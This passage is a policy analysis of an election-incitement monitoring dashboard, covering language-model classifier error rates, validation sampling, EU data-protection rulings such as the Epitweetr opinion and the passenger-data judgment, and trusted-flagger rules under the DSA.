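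Extremist groups also use slang that outsiders don't understand. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could recognise such terms from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynistic one. The best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 64% on Stormfront's vocabulary and 80% on Incels'. Showing the models example posts raised recall but lowered precision.

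On the Incels forum, "going ER" means committing a mass murder, after the killer Elliot Rodger. In one of the researchers' examples, the model Llama 3.3 translated it as "experiencing extreme emotional distress or rage". A dashboard using that model would probably give a low score to a post that used the phrase to announce an attack. But when the researchers trained a smaller classifier on posts from the forums, it got better at detecting radical content in a separate English and French dataset.

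#### Political slant

In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), researchers inserted different politicians' names into the same sentences and asked language models to judge the sentiment. The models rated left-leaning politicians more positively and far-right ones more negatively, with stronger effects in English, French and Spanish. The study tested sentiment rather than incitement, but a dashboard with the same bias could count identical threats against two candidates differently.

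The instructions in a prompt can also change the result. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports that when models were given a left-wing or right-wing persona, two of the larger ones became more sensitive to hate against their assigned side. No sensible operator would assign a persona, so this is weak evidence about ordinary use. It is still a reason to publish the prompt, because a few words can slant the results politically.

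#### Change over time

New words appear quickly in a campaign, and old ones change meaning. Earlier studies reviewed in *HALTT* (2026) consistently found that hate speech classifiers perform much worse on posts written long before or after their training data. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 3,000 English Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on the 2017 posts to 0.60 on those from 2022.

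This fall is hard to attribute to changes in language, because GPT-4o's training data ran until 2023 and presumably included language from all those years. F1 also falls when hateful posts become rarer, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. The researchers' other experiment isolates the effect of new words better. They replaced a word in each sentence with a newly coined one of the same meaning, which should have left the label unchanged. Six of the 20 models changed their answer more than 10% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 9% of the time. Good results on standard benchmarks did not predict which models would do best in either experiment.

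### A validation procedure

The operator should test the classifier on the posts the dashboard collects. Before the test, it should freeze the model version, prompt, threshold and labelling guide, since changing any of them can change the error rates. It then draws one random sample from the week's flagged posts and another from the unflagged posts. Two people label each sampled post without seeing its score, and a third settles disagreements.

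With the strict threshold, a typical result might look like this. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, meaning that about 95 of every 100 ranges calculated this way would contain the true number.

| Sample | Posts labelled | Inciting posts found | Estimate for the whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts | 1,000 | 750 | 3,000 (2,900 to 3,100) |
| Unflagged posts | 10,000 | 20 | 2,000 (1,200 to 3,100) |
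| Both together | 11,000 | 770 | 5,000 (4,200 to 6,100) |

The operator can therefore report a prevalence of 0.5%, with a range of 0.42% to 0.61%. The same samples give a precision of 75%, plus or minus about three points, and a recall of 60%, with a range of 49% to 71%. The recall estimate is so uncertain because it depends on just 20 missed posts. Labelling the samples at ten seconds a post would take two labellers about 60 hours in total, not counting the time to settle disagreements.

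The formula for correcting totals would be much less precise with the lenient threshold. Checking 10,000 ordinary posts would put the false positive rate between about 1.7% and 2.3%, so the corrected prevalence could be anything from 0.2% to 0.8%, even if the operator knew the recall exactly.

The operator should also compare these results with what it could learn without a classifier. If people labelled 10,000 posts drawn at random from the million, they would find about 50 that incite violence, which gives an estimated range of 0.37% to 0.66% for the share of such posts. The classifier narrows that range by roughly a third, a useful but modest gain. An operator that wants only a weekly total will have to explain why it needs to score a million posts to get it.

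*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes PPI++, a method that uses the classifier to adjust the estimate from such a random sample. If the classifier flags 0.5% of the sample but only 0.4% of the million posts, the sample probably contains a higher share of violent posts than the full set, so the method lowers the estimate. With the strict threshold and 10,000 labels, this would reduce the margin of error from about 0.14 to 0.10 percentage points. The human labels must come from the same set of posts, so the operator can't reuse labels from another country or an earlier election.

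Very rare categories may need a different design. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) warns that at a prevalence near one in a thousand, ordinary classifier errors make a corrected count meaningless. The study, which looked for pregnant women in police crash reports, first narrowed the reports to a group in which 78% did involve a pregnant woman, then corrected for errors only within that group. An election dashboard could do the same with posts that mention both a weapon and an electoral office, but it would have to label its figure as a count of those posts, since it would miss every threat worded differently.

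#### Groups, labellers and later weeks

The operator needs to measure errors separately for each language or large dialect group. With 2,000 ordinary posts in each, it could distinguish a false positive rate of 2% (95% confidence interval 1.4% to 2.6%) from one of 4% (3.1% to 4.9%). It shouldn't guess individual voters' dialect or ethnicity to sort the posts, because that would create more sensitive data. Volunteers can instead write or translate test posts in their own dialect.

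Test posts are also the best way to look for specific faults. The operator can swap the names of candidates from different parties, put a threat inside quotation marks or replace an ordinary word with campaign slang, and see whether the score changes when it shouldn't. The operator must keep these posts out of the samples used to estimate prevalence, because they don't reflect what voters write.

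The labellers make mistakes too, and when incitement is rare their false positives matter as much as the classifier's. If they wrongly mark 0.2% of ordinary posts as inciting, a random sample of 10,000 posts that contains 50 inciting ones will seem to contain about 70. In *HateDay*, all three labellers agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but the remaining 6.6% is more than nine times the share of hateful tweets. Some of the disagreement was probably about whether a tweet was merely offensive. Someone with local knowledge should therefore recheck every post that the labellers marked as inciting.

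The published range should reflect chance variation in both the week's posts and the validation sample. A range that treats the error rates as exact will be too narrow. The usual method is bootstrapping, in which a computer redraws the samples thousands of times and recalculates the result each time. The range won't cover changes in the error rates after the test, so the operator should also label 500 new flags every week. This would measure precision to within about four points, enough to detect a fall from 75% to 65%. The operator should repeat the full test whenever it changes the model or the definition, or when an event such as an attack on a polling station changes what people are writing about.

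### The passenger-data ruling

EU law requires airlines to send passengers' booking data to a special unit in each member state. To find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, software compares the data with police databases and with criteria the authorities set in advance. Officials must review every match before passing it on. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law that put this system into effect. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the underlying directive in June 2022, but only after reading it narrowly.

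The judges noted that at least five out of six people whom the software identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. Its precision was therefore at most 17%, almost the same as the election dashboard's 18% at the lenient threshold. They held that this did not make the system unsuitable, because it had already helped to find passengers who posed a risk, but that its suitability "essentially depends" on the human review that follows. A regulator could cite this to defend the dashboard at the lenient threshold, provided that people actually check the flags. Checking 24,400 flags a week at a minute each would take about 400 hours, compared with about 67 hours at the strict threshold.

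The court also required reviewers to check each match against clear, objective criteria and to look for discriminatory results as well as mistakes. The unit must document its work, and if a reviewer's conclusion differs from the software's result, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's. They may not base a decision that seriously affects someone on the software alone, and they must regularly review its criteria to reduce false matches. Even neutrally worded criteria must not put people at a particular disadvantage because of characteristics such as ethnic origin or political opinions. This requirement is a serious problem for a classifier whose false positive rate is twice as high in a minority language.

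For developers, the most important part of the ruling concerns machine learning. The directive calls the criteria "pre-determined", and the court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight they give them, without human intervention or review. The judges added that it may be impossible to understand why an opaque program produced a match. That would make the match hard for officials to review and for the passenger to challenge in court.

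Read narrowly, this interprets one word in a directive about air travel. It doesn't prohibit a classifier that learned from labelled posts and then stays fixed until someone tests and approves a new version. The concern about opacity applies more widely, because it rests on the Charter right to an effective remedy, and nobody can fully explain why even a fixed neural network gave the voter's post a score of 0.83. A court could extend that concern to the regulator's list of named voters. It is much less relevant to a weekly total, which leads to no decision about anyone, and none of this binds the newsroom directly.

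Another difference between the two systems helps the regulator, because booking data is private, while the voter chose to post in public. But the directive prohibits processing data that reveals political opinions, and the election dashboard processes little else. The court also accepted the screening only for terrorism and serious crime, and some of the threats the dashboard counts may be fairly minor offences.

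The regulator would be wise to follow the ruling on both self-learning and human review. If it rents a language model that the vendor can update at any time, the scoring might change mid-campaign without the regulator's approval. The contract should therefore guarantee a fixed version until after the vote. A reviewer who confirms a flag should write down a reason based on the words of the post and their context, because the voter could not challenge a bare classifier score such as 0.83.

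## Showing that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate

Even if an operator knows its classifier's error rates exactly, it still has to show that it needs the data, that no less intrusive method would be enough, and that the benefit justifies the effect on people's rights. The ECDC, the EU's disease-control agency, tried to show this for Epitweetr, its Twitter dashboard, but in November 2023 the EDPS explained at length why the attempt had failed.

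### How Epitweetr worked

Epitweetr searched Twitter for the scientific and common names of diseases in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and staff added keywords as new topics emerged, such as COVID-19 in 2020. It covered 70 topics, according to an evaluation written partly by ECDC staff (Espinosa, Wijermans and colleagues, 2022, *Epitweetr*).

A machine-learning model estimated which place each tweet was about. It picked out words that looked like place names, searched for them in a public database of places, and accepted the best match if its score was above a set minimum. The software also estimated where the author was, using the profile and other account data.

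Staff received an email alert when a day's count for a topic and country was unusually high compared with the previous seven days. The calculation gave less weight to days that were themselves unusual and ignored retweets and quotations.

The dashboard displayed only totals and common words, but the ECDC also stored the tweets and their authors' details. Its privacy statement said it kept this raw data for six months, but an internal document said it would keep the data until the pilot project ended in 2025.

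The ECDC asked for the EDPS's view in July 2021, when the pilot was already running. EU bodies must request this kind of consultation before they start, so the EDPS declared the request inadmissible and issued an opinion with recommendations instead. By then Twitter's paywall had shut the tool down, but the ECDC wanted guidance in case it started something similar.

### A mission is not a legal basis

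The ECDC's founding regulation required it to collect "relevant scientific and technical data" and to identify emerging threats to health. The EDPS agreed that watching social media for outbreaks fitted this mission. But the regulation did not mention monitoring public posts, the people affected or any specific safeguards, so nobody reading it could have foreseen that the agency would collect their tweets. A 2022 amendment let the ECDC develop ways to access health data, including publicly available data. The EDPS found this too general as well, and noted that it mainly concerned research.

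The ECDC had also cited its own strategy and work programme. The work programme mentioned a pilot study of social media trends, but the EDPS replied that an interference with fundamental rights should be based on something with more democratic legitimacy than an agency's internal planning document.

The EDPS was much more lenient with the ECDC than with the asylum office, whose monitoring it had banned. It asked for an amendment to the regulation, but in the meantime it allowed the ECDC to rely on published internal rules that stated the purpose, the people and data covered, the storage periods and the safeguards. This is a little awkward, since the agency would still be writing the rules for its own interference. The EDPS treated the interference as less serious because the project was a pilot and because it did not target individuals. A regulator that keeps a list of flagged voters could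 not rely on the second reason.

### Judging how serious the interference is

The EDPS judged how serious the ECDC's interference was using several factors from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice: how sensitive the data is, whether people know about the processing, how many people it affects, how accessible the data is to the public, and whether software applies pre-set models to it.

It also checked Epitweetr against its own list of warning signs for high-risk processing. Four applied, because Epitweetr systematically monitored publicly accessible spaces, processed sensitive data, operated on a large scale and used new technology such as machine learning. Two signs normally indicate that a serious interference is likely.

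The election dashboard would also show all four signs, whether a newsroom or a regulator ran it. The list is crude, because a chart of tweets about flu and a file on angry voters get the same result. An operator can use the list to recognise that an interference is serious and needs justifying, but still has to work out how serious it is.

### Why being useful was not enough

The EDPS's *Necessity Toolkit* (2017) is a checklist for people who draft or examine EU laws. The EDPS applied its four steps to the ECDC:

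1. Describe the measure and its purpose in detail.
2. Identify the rights that it limits.
3. State the objective that the measure has to serve.
4. Show that the measure is effective and is the least intrusive way to meet that objective.

The ECDC had problems at the first step because its description left out the sensitive data in the tweets and the separate monitoring its staff did by hand. It was more open about the rights affected, and acknowledged that people might become reluctant to express themselves. Its objective of detecting outbreaks early was clear.

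At the last step, the ECDC compared Epitweetr with two alternatives. Staff could keep reading selected accounts, which would be slower, miss more and take more people. Or the ECDC could obtain Twitter's full dataset, which would be excessive. Epitweetr looked like a sensible middle course only because the second alternative was so extreme. The EDPS answered that a measure is not necessary merely because it "might prove useful". The ECDC had to show that the tool was essential, not just the cheapest or most convenient option. The EDPS also told it to consider whether it could do the same work with anonymous data.

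This may seem harsh, since speed is more than a convenience in an outbreak. The ECDC also had better evidence than its paperwork suggested. Espinosa and colleagues compared Epitweetr with staff who monitored Twitter by hand over six weeks in autumn 2020. Together, the two methods found 454 real health events, including 185 that only the software found and 120 that only the staff found. For 16 events that both found, the software typically led to confirmation about two days earlier.

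The EDPS did not discuss these results in its opinion. They are good evidence that reading by hand could not replace the software. But the evaluation did not test a version of Epitweetr that deleted usernames on arrival. Such a version would probably have found nearly all the same events, because the alerts depended on the number of tweets, not on who wrote them.

The ECDC also argued that the monitoring was proportionate, partly because it collected less than 1% of the world's tweets and few staff could see the ones it collected. The EDPS told it to redo this assessment, since a measure has to be necessary before its benefits can be weighed against its harms. The 1% figure was a weak argument anyway, because leaving out other people's tweets does not protect someone whose tweet is in the database.

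### What the impact assessment left out

In a data protection impact assessment, an operator describes the planned processing, tests whether it is necessary and proportionate, and explains how it will reduce the risks to people. The ECDC had written one for Epitweetr and found no high risks. Yet in its letter to the EDPS, the ECDC worried that it could not inform so many people, who would therefore be unable to exercise their rights.

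The assessment did not consider sensitive data. The EDPS pointed out that people tweet about testing positive for COVID-19, and that profile descriptions often mention politics, religion or sexual orientation. It also warned the ECDC not to apply conclusions about Twitter to other platforms, which hold different kinds of data.

Political opinions were a by-product for Epitweetr, but they appear in almost every post in the election dashboard, so the operator has to assess them as the main subject. The assessment should also include the classifier's measured error rates for each language and describe what could happen to a voter whose post it wrongly flags. It should cover the harm the dashboard can do when it works as designed, as well as the risks from leaks and hackers.

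### Why the ECDC did not have to write to every author

The EDPS considered that when staff picked out a person's post by hand and quoted it, they could normally send that person a standard message about the processing. It accepted that individual messages were not required for the automated monitoring.

EU data protection law does not require an operator to collect or keep identifying details solely to comply with that law. The ECDC did not need to know who wrote the tweets, and identifying people to contact them would have made the monitoring more intrusive. It could also rely on an exemption for cases where informing everyone would take disproportionate effort. In return, it had to publish a privacy statement that mentioned the sensitive data and explained why it was not contacting people. Anyone who supplied enough information for the ECDC to find their tweets could still exercise their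 rights.

The EDPS said that the ECDC did not, in principle, have the information it needed to contact authors, but this is hard to reconcile with Epitweetr's collection of their screen names. The argument that contacting them would take disproportionate effort is more convincing.

The regulator's list of flagged posts is different because it contains names that the regulator wants. At the strict threshold, the list would hold about 4,000 posts a week, and sending 4,000 standard messages is not obviously disproportionate. The regulator might have a reason to delay a message that would warn somebody planning an attack, but this would not justify withholding messages from everyone on the list.

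### What the ECDC changed

The ECDC now uses Episomer, and its published rules address several of the criticisms. They include reasons for the storage periods: raw posts are kept for three months in case the tool breaks down, and totals for six months because diseases are seasonal. According to Espinosa, staff can delete or anonymise a particular user's data on request. The ECDC's *Information on social media monitoring for epidemic intelligence purposes* includes an email address where people can ask whether the agency is processing their posts.

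Two weaknesses remain. The ECDC's privacy notice still cites the general mission in the founding regulation as the legal basis, although it links to the more detailed internal rules. Those rules also let the ECDC add a platform without fully updating its impact assessment if it collects only public posts and does not change the categories of personal data, the processing or the safeguards. This may be reasonable for two very similar platforms, but it comes close to the shortcut the EDPS warned against.

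### From outbreaks to elections

ECDC says that anyone can adapt Episomer to other fields by changing its topics and keywords. An election regulator, for example, could replace "measles" with "ballot box" in an afternoon. It would have to answer the same questions about necessity, and it could rely on a general notice if it did not need to identify anyone.

An election regulator could not rely so easily on the ECDC's legal grounds. EU law has a specific exception for sensitive data needed to protect public health. The regulator would need another exception, such as the one for a substantial public interest, which requires a law with suitable safeguards.

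The two tools also have different consequences for authors. A tweet about a fever is evidence about a virus, and health officials can check an alert with a hospital or ministry. A post that scores 0.83 for incitement is evidence against the person who wrote it, and no comparable source can confirm what a voter meant by "pay the electoral office a visit". An electoral authority may well resent people who say that it rigged the count, whereas a health agency has little reason to resent people who mention a fever.

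Even the alert rule needs changing. Suppose people write 100,000 posts about the election on an ordinary day and 200,000 on the day before the vote, and 0.5% incite violence on both days. The number of inciting posts rises from 500 to 1,000, so a seven-day rule would probably trigger an alert although the share has not changed. The electoral office may need the number to plan its security, but a newsroom reporting a rise in extremism should look at the share.

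### Five designs for the election dashboard

In comments on the EDPS's draft guidelines on proportionality, EDRi (2019), a network of European digital rights groups, argued that a new measure cannot pass the test until somebody has assessed how well existing measures with a similar purpose work. For the election dashboard, these would include the platforms' own moderation and the electoral office's log of threats. If the office's staff already report nearly every serious threat to the police, the dashboard adds little to their safety.

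If there is still a gap, the operator has several ways to fill it:

| Design | What the operator holds | What it can show | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published statistics | No posts | What platforms say they removed, and how quickly | Anything the platforms missed |
| Random sample | 10,000 posts a week, labelled by people | The national share of inciting posts | Local trends and most individual threats |
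| Totals without usernames | A million posts a week, for a few days | National and local trends | Repeat authors across weeks, and an easy way to follow up a threat |
| List of public figures | Posts by candidates and parties | What influential people are saying | Everything that ordinary voters write |
| Full individual monitoring | A million posts a week, with names, scores and past posts | Who posts threats repeatedly | Little information, but by far the most privacy |

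The sample is enough for a newsroom that wants to report how common incitement is. It gives a national figure almost as precise as the classifier's, and would easily show a doubling from 0.5% to 1%. But it is almost useless for studying any one town. If a town produces 1% of the posts, the sample contains about 100 of them, and on average fewer than one will incite violence. The sample also has only a 1% chance of including any given post, such as an announcement that a group will burn down the electoral office on Friday.

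Scoring every post detects local changes much better. The same town would have 10,000 posts a week, about 50 of them inciting. At the strict threshold, the dashboard would flag about 40 posts there, ten of them wrongly. If the number of inciting posts doubled, it would flag about 70, a large enough change for staff to notice. A regulator that needs local warnings therefore has a real argument for processing the full million posts, but not for keeping the names.

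To produce totals without usernames, the software can delete the author's details as soon as a post arrives and the text once staff have had a few days to check it. Until then, the text is still personal data. The main drawback is that one person who posts 200 threats looks like 200 people. To avoid this, the operator could give each account a random code that changes every week. It could then count how many different people had posted threats that week, but could not follow anyone from one week to the next.

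The ECDC's *Internal Procedure on Manual Monitoring of Social Media for Epidemic Intelligence* describes how staff monitor a list of about 100 accounts on X and 40 on Facebook, usually checking them once or twice a day. They send a message to the individuals they follow, and they review the list of individual accounts every two years. But the ECDC says in its guide to Episomer that analysing trends can pick up signals earlier, including some that a list of accounts would miss.

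A list of candidates to monitor suits a newsroom, because candidates have chosen a public role and a call to violence from one of them could reach many people. The list would miss most of the threats that voters send to candidates. It is also riskier for a regulator to use, since choosing which politicians to watch is a political act. A neutral rule, such as including every candidate on the ballot, would reduce that risk.

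Full individual monitoring loses the least information, but most of the questions it helps answer are ones a dashboard operator should not be asking. An operator can estimate how common incitement is without looking at a voter's earlier posts. Police may need a person's earlier posts when they suspect that person of planning an attack, and they have their own powers for such cases.

### The people whom monitoring might protect

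People threatened by extremist posts also have rights, and the European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required states to protect them.

*Beizaras and Levickas v. Lithuania* (2020) concerned a photograph of two young men kissing, which one of them had posted on his public Facebook page. It attracted hundreds of hateful comments, including calls to kill the couple. Prosecutors refused to open an investigation, and the Lithuanian courts upheld the refusal, partly because they thought the photograph provocative. The Strasbourg court found that the authorities had discriminated against the men and failed to protect their private life.

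*Delfi v. Estonia* (2015) concerned a news website whose readers posted threats and abuse about the main shareholder of a ferry company. The site removed the comments on the day he complained, but by then they had been online for about six weeks. Estonian courts ordered the site to pay him €320, and the Strasbourg court accepted this. It observed that a large commercial news site is better able to watch the internet continuously than a potential victim.

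One argument for monitoring is that a clerk at an electoral office cannot read a million posts a week to find out who is threatening her. Threats can also silence people. If they lead election staff to resign and candidates to withdraw, the harm to democratic debate is at least as real as the chilling effect of a dashboard, and perhaps easier to document.

However, neither case requires the state to monitor everyone. The Lithuanian couple already had the comments and needed a prosecutor willing to investigate them. Delfi was responsible for comments under its own articles, on pages that it controlled and earned money from. A government that cites these judgments in support of a dashboard should first show that it investigates the threats people report. If it does, the duty to protect strengthens the case for local alerts, but it adds very little to the case for keeping records on voters who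 have threatened nobody.

### The debate over unavoidable errors

Any design that uses a classifier will get some posts wrong. In *Governing Online Speech*, which is about content moderation by platforms, Douek (2021) argues that this is no reason to reject such systems. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook took action on more than 105 million pieces of content, not counting spam and fake accounts. At that scale even a very careful system makes a huge number of mistakes, so Douek thinks people should ask which kinds of mistake a platform should prefer and how many are acceptable, rather than whether it made any.

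Douek's main example is Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical face masks in March 2020. The software blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals but let some profiteers' advertisements through. Facebook could have reduced one kind of error by accepting more of the other, but it could not have avoided both. Douek adds that courts also make mistakes and that no legal system guarantees everyone a correct decision.

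The Strasbourg court, by contrast, judges individual statements. As in *Perinçek*, it examines who said what to whom and in what circumstances. It would not accept that a state may punish a harmless remark because its system is right 75% of the time. Douek's approach and the court's can coexist if they govern different decisions. An operator has to consider error rates when it chooses a threshold or publishes a total, but when it takes action affecting a particular person, it must assess what that person said.

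Douek's argument is also weaker for a regulator than for a platform. Facebook has to make decisions about its users' posts, because leaving a post online is a decision too, but a regulator can decide not to run a dashboard. The volume of speech means that monitoring will produce errors, but it doesn't show that the state needs to monitor.

Douek recognises that companies could use the inevitability of error as an excuse. In August 2020 Facebook failed to remove an event page on which a militia called for people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Mark Zuckerberg called this an "operational mistake". It later emerged that users had reported the event 455 times, which made up 66% of all reports about events that day. Douek therefore wants platforms to be much more open about their error rates. She also accepts that some tools may be too inaccurate to use at all, and that procedural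 protections should be stronger when the consequences are more severe.

#### Objections that better software would not answer

Some critics would object even if the errors disappeared. Llansó (2020), in *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem*, argues that filters that check material before it appears are a prior restraint, meaning that they stop people from speaking before anyone has decided that their speech is unlawful. Making the filters more accurate does not change that. Chiao and Harel (2023), in *Content Moderation Online*, similarly distinguish punishing speech afterwards from preventing it in advance, which they call a form of censorship.

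This objection does not apply directly to a dashboard, because a dashboard does not block anything. It would apply if a platform began to delete whatever the regulator's software flagged. But Llansó's reasoning has a close parallel in privacy law. Even a dashboard that never made a mistake would hold a record of what a million posts revealed about people's politics, and the operator would have to justify that record.

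Robert Gorwa, Reuben Binns and Christian Katzenbach (2020) accepted that automated moderation would remain in use, but worried that even a well-designed system could make moderation harder to understand and hide the political nature of decisions about speech. The election dashboard's threshold of 0.8 is an example, because this seemingly technical setting determines how much angry speech ends up in a chart about violence. Gillespie (2020), in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, goes further and doubts whether platforms should automate moderation even if they could do it effectively.

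#### The discussion since then

Douek developed the argument in a later article, calling the usual academic picture of content moderation outdated and too focused on a few famous decisions. The title of *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a reply in the Harvard Law Review Forum, suggests that few scholars really held that picture. The dispute is partly about who deserves credit for an idea, and it matters less to a dashboard's operator, who must consider both the system and the individual post.

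By 2026 even some long-standing critics of automated moderation regarded it as permanent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argued in 2020 that the automated moderation introduced during the pandemic should be temporary. Its *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* concludes that the practice has become the norm. EFF still describes its failures as a predictable result of using software to judge language, culture and context at scale. But it also says that automation can spare human moderators from viewing horrific material, and that AI models might become more precise.

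Much of the recent discussion concerns large language models. *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation* (Hendrix, 2025) is an interview with Marlena Wisniak, main author of a European Center for Not-for-Profit Law report on their risks and opportunities. A language model can take account of a whole conversation if the operator supplies it, so it may recognise a joke or quotation that an older classifier would flag. This helps with accuracy but makes necessity harder to show, because the operator has to collect more posts, including replies from people who never used an election keyword. The operator should test whether the extra data reduces errors enough to justify collecting it.

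### How purpose changes the acceptable error rate

Epitweetr would have been far too inaccurate for drawing up a list of suspects. In the six-week evaluation it sent 11,313 alerts, about 365 every working day. Staff thought 448 were worth checking, and 334 of these were real events, or 3% of all alerts. The software identified the correct country for 30.1% of the tweets in a test sample. Espinosa and colleagues still judged the tool good enough for early warning.

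That judgement is reasonable because a false alarm did little harm, while a real alert could help to contain an outbreak. When an alarm was false, a member of staff only glanced at a topic, a place and a few common words before moving on.

A simple calculation shows how precision and purpose are related. Call the benefit of acting on a correct flag B, the harm of acting on a wrong one H, and the precision p. On average, acting on flags does more good than harm if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means:

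> p > H / (B + H)

If finding a real outbreak does 50 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the precision has to be above 1/51, or about 2%, and Epitweetr meets that requirement. If the regulator sends every flag straight to the police, and a mistaken visit to a voter does as much harm as a justified visit does good, the precision has to be above 50%. The election dashboard's precision is 18% at the lenient threshold, which is too low, and 75% at the strict one, which is enough. If a mistaken visit does nine times as much harm as a justified one does good, the precision has to be above 90%, and the dashboard falls short at both thresholds.

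The formula is useful mainly because the operator has to state how bad it thinks a mistake would be. It doesn't give the values of B and H, and people will disagree about them. Douek makes a similar point about weighing free speech against safety, which she likens to comparing "the length of a line with the weight of a rock". The formula also covers only flagged posts, so an operator that wants to protect election staff has to decide separately how many missed threats it would accept.

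A system that performs well on average can still wrongly flag a particular person's post. At 75% precision, about 1,000 of the 4,000 posts flagged each week are harmless, and the voter's remark about the electoral office may be among them.

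## Acting on what the dashboard flags

The flag on the voter's remark about visiting the electoral office is one of about 4,000 in a weekly total, which the operator can correct for wrong flags. If a police officer visits the voter because of that flag, no such correction is possible, and the voter bears the whole error if the visit is unjustified. An error rate that is tolerable in a statistic can therefore make the same flag a disproportionate ground for action.

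The law also treats each further step separately. Under the GDPR, a controller that collected posts for one purpose may not reuse them for an incompatible one. Naming the voter, having the post removed or calling the police would each limit the voter's rights in a new way, so a regulator would need legal authority for each.

### Publishing a trend

A national trend identifies nobody, but the risk of identifying someone grows as the operator breaks the figures down into smaller areas or shorter periods. A town with 40 flags a week, for example, averages fewer than six a day. If the regulator published daily figures for each town, local people might guess, rightly or wrongly, whose post had caused a jump.

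Timing is mainly a problem for the regulator. If it announces a surge in threats two days before the vote, it is intervening in the campaign, whether or not it means to. It can avoid the suspicion that it chose the date for political effect by fixing its publication dates in advance. A newsroom can publish when it likes, but if its headline reports 5,000 calls to violence, it should also report that the other 995,000 posts contained none.

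### Naming a speaker in a story

In *Axel Springer AG v. Germany* (2012), a newspaper had named a television actor after police arrested him for possessing cocaine at the Munich beer festival. German courts banned most of the coverage, and the European Court of Human Rights found that the ban violated Article 10. The actor was well known, the arrest had happened in public, and the prosecutor's office had confirmed the facts.

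A classifier's score alone does not confirm anything. The reporter should first open the post on the platform, because the dashboard's copy may be out of date and the author may have since corrected the post. The reporter then has to establish that the account belongs to the person it names, especially if that person is a candidate, because people often impersonate candidates. Before publication, the reporter should give the author a fair chance to respond.

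Context can change the meaning of a post. If the voter was replying to an announcement of an authorised demonstration outside the electoral office, the "visit" is a protest. The reporter should read the conversation before and after the post, including anything the author wrote when others objected.

The speaker's public role affects how much scrutiny they must accept. A candidate who calls for violence is seeking power over other people, so voters have good reason to know. Whether a party's unpaid local organiser should face the same scrutiny is less clear, and may depend on whether the post used the party's name or reached its members. Even with a candidate, the story should quote the words and leave out the dashboard's score, which would look like independent evidence of guilt.

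The regulator shouldn't publicly name anyone. In *Allenet de Ribemont v. France* (1995), senior officials had told a press conference that a man under arrest had instigated a murder, and the Strasbourg court held that they had violated the presumption of innocence. A regulator that published a list of inciters would risk a similar violation if anyone on it faced charges.

### Asking a platform about its systems

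A regulator can use flags to check whether a platform handles threats properly. Suppose human reviewers have confirmed 200 threats against election staff, and 150 of them were still online three days later. The regulator could ask how many users had reported them, how long moderators took to respond, and whether moderators were slower in one language. It can compare the answers with the company's risk assessment and audit, using the library that Scott and Jahangir describe.

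EFF and ARTICLE 19 (2026), two organisations that defend free expression, warn against relying too heavily on individual moderation decisions, because systemic risks also come from design choices such as recommender systems. For example, a threat that the platform recommended to forty thousand people is a different problem from one that only forty people saw. The Commission's guidelines for platforms on elections may suggest further questions, and the European Board for Digital Services (2026) says a revised version should appear before the end of 2026.

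A regulator's question risks becoming a removal request. If the regulator attaches links to 150 posts, the platform will probably delete them before it answers, because the regulator can fine it. The regulator should ask for the platform's own figures first. If it needs examples, it can use posts the platform has already removed.

### Asking a platform to remove a post

Article 16 of the DSA requires platforms to give anyone an easy way to report content they consider illegal. In practice, reporting often works badly. EU DisinfoLab's *Your report is important to us* describes the forms as lengthy and burdensome. The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging* gives removal rates of about 19% for antisemitic posts that users had flagged and 18% for those they had not. Some of those posts may have been lawful, but the figures suggest that an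 ordinary user's report makes little difference.

#### Trusted flaggers

Under Article 22, a Digital Services Coordinator can make an organisation a *trusted flagger*. The organisation must show expertise in a kind of illegal content, independence from platforms, and diligent, accurate and objective work. Platforms must then deal with its notices first and without undue delay. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* states that flaggers only notify platforms, which alone decide what to remove.

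There were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states on 6 November 2026, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026). They include child protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers and anti-piracy firms. A handful are public bodies, such as financial supervisors that flag scams, but none is an EU agency or a police force. HateAid in Germany and ZARA in Austria are among those that cover illegal speech. A few, including Debunk EU in Lithuania, also list "negative effects on civic discourse and elections" as an area of expertise. That description is uncomfortably broad for a system meant for illegal content, since a post can harm civic debate without breaking any law.

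On 27 October 2026, the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU border agency, run a centre that would both monitor public social media posts about migration and borders and notify platforms of illegal ones. The centre would apply for trusted flagger status. Frontex could also ask national authorities to order a post's removal or demand information about its author. The monitoring would cover disinformation, much of which is lawful.

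Gullo (2026), in *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat*, reports that EFF and 27 other organisations asked the Commission to withdraw its plan to make Frontex a trusted flagger. They fear that platforms would treat a notice from Frontex as an order. The Commission replies that its proposal respects the difference between notices and orders. Yet its draft guidelines, published in May, recommended against giving trusted flagger status to authorities that can order removals. The guidelines cited as good practice a coordinator's refusal to give the status to a market surveillance authority because platforms could not tell in which capacity the authority was writing.

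The draft would still admit a department that has no such powers and is autonomous enough from the rest of its authority. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers* objects that the Commission does not explain how much autonomy is enough. It also points out that a police unit may be unable to order removals and still have an interest in prosecuting the person who posted the content. EDRi's *Trusted Flaggers guide for designation* (2023) had already advised coordinators to refuse to designate police forces, arguing that flagging makes the police judges of speech.

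#### Europol's referrals

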